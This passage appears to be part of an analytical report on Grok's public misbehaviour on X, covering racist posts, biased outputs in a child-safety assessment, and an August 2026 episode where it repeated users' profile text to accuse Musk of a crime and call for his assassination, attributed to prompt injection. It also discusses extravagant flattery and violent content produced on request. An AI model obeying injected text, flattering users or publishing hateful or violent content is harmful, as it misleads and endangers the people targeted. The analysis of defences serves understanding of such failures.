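In March 2026, X was investigating "hate-filled, racist posts" that Grok had produced in response to users' prompts, according to a Sky News report cited by Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the accompanying video, and X and xAI didn't immediately comment. As described, this is the later episode most like July 2025, but without the posts and prompts, it's impossible to tell whether Grok produced racist content that users hadn't asked for.

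Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) assessed Grok more systematically, though as a product for young people and not as the reply bot. It found biased responses, sexually violent language and inappropriate answers to "edgy" or "offensive" inputs, even with Kids Mode switched on. So six months after the fixes, Grok's tendency to go along with an offensive user wasn't confined to X.

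In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination. It was repeating inflammatory text from users' profiles on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Grok blamed prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow outside text as if it were an instruction. Grok's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, as it was in July 2025, but this time it matches what reporters described.

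There is no reason to suspect that xAI wanted these posts. Thirteen months after xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before posting, the bot published a call to kill a named person, which is among the easiest things for a filter to recognise. The promised filter may have covered only hate speech in a narrow sense, it may have failed, or xAI may never have put it in place.

### Does the bot treat posts as guidance?

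In both the surname case and the August posts, text that Grok should have used as material for an answer determined what it said. The same happened in the mirrored replies of 8 July, but by xAI's account, the appended instructions then told the bot to reflect the tone of posts. There is no sign of such an instruction in August 2026, yet users' text still determined what the bot said. That makes it more likely that the July instructions strengthened a tendency the bot already had, as Migliarini and colleagues' data on tone-matching also suggest.

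Confusion between posts and instructions explains the November flattery less well. A user's request is supposed to guide the answer, so a bot that gives extravagant praise on request hasn't mistaken a post for an instruction. The same is true of the violent scenes about Stancil. In both cases Grok failed to refuse a request, which better separation between instructions and posts wouldn't prevent.

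xAI is also not alone in having this weakness. Prompt injection troubles every company that lets a language model read text from strangers, because the model receives orders and material in the same form. What makes the @grok bot unusually exposed is that anyone on X can put text in front of it and the answer appears in public moments later. Several versions of the model have come and gone since July 2025, so the persistence of the problem points more to this arrangement than to a defect peculiar to Grok 3.

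It also suggests why xAI's prompt repairs have been so narrow. An instruction to distrust posts is only more text for the model to process, and the posts may influence the reply more than the instruction does. A filter outside the model can check the finished reply regardless of which had more influence.
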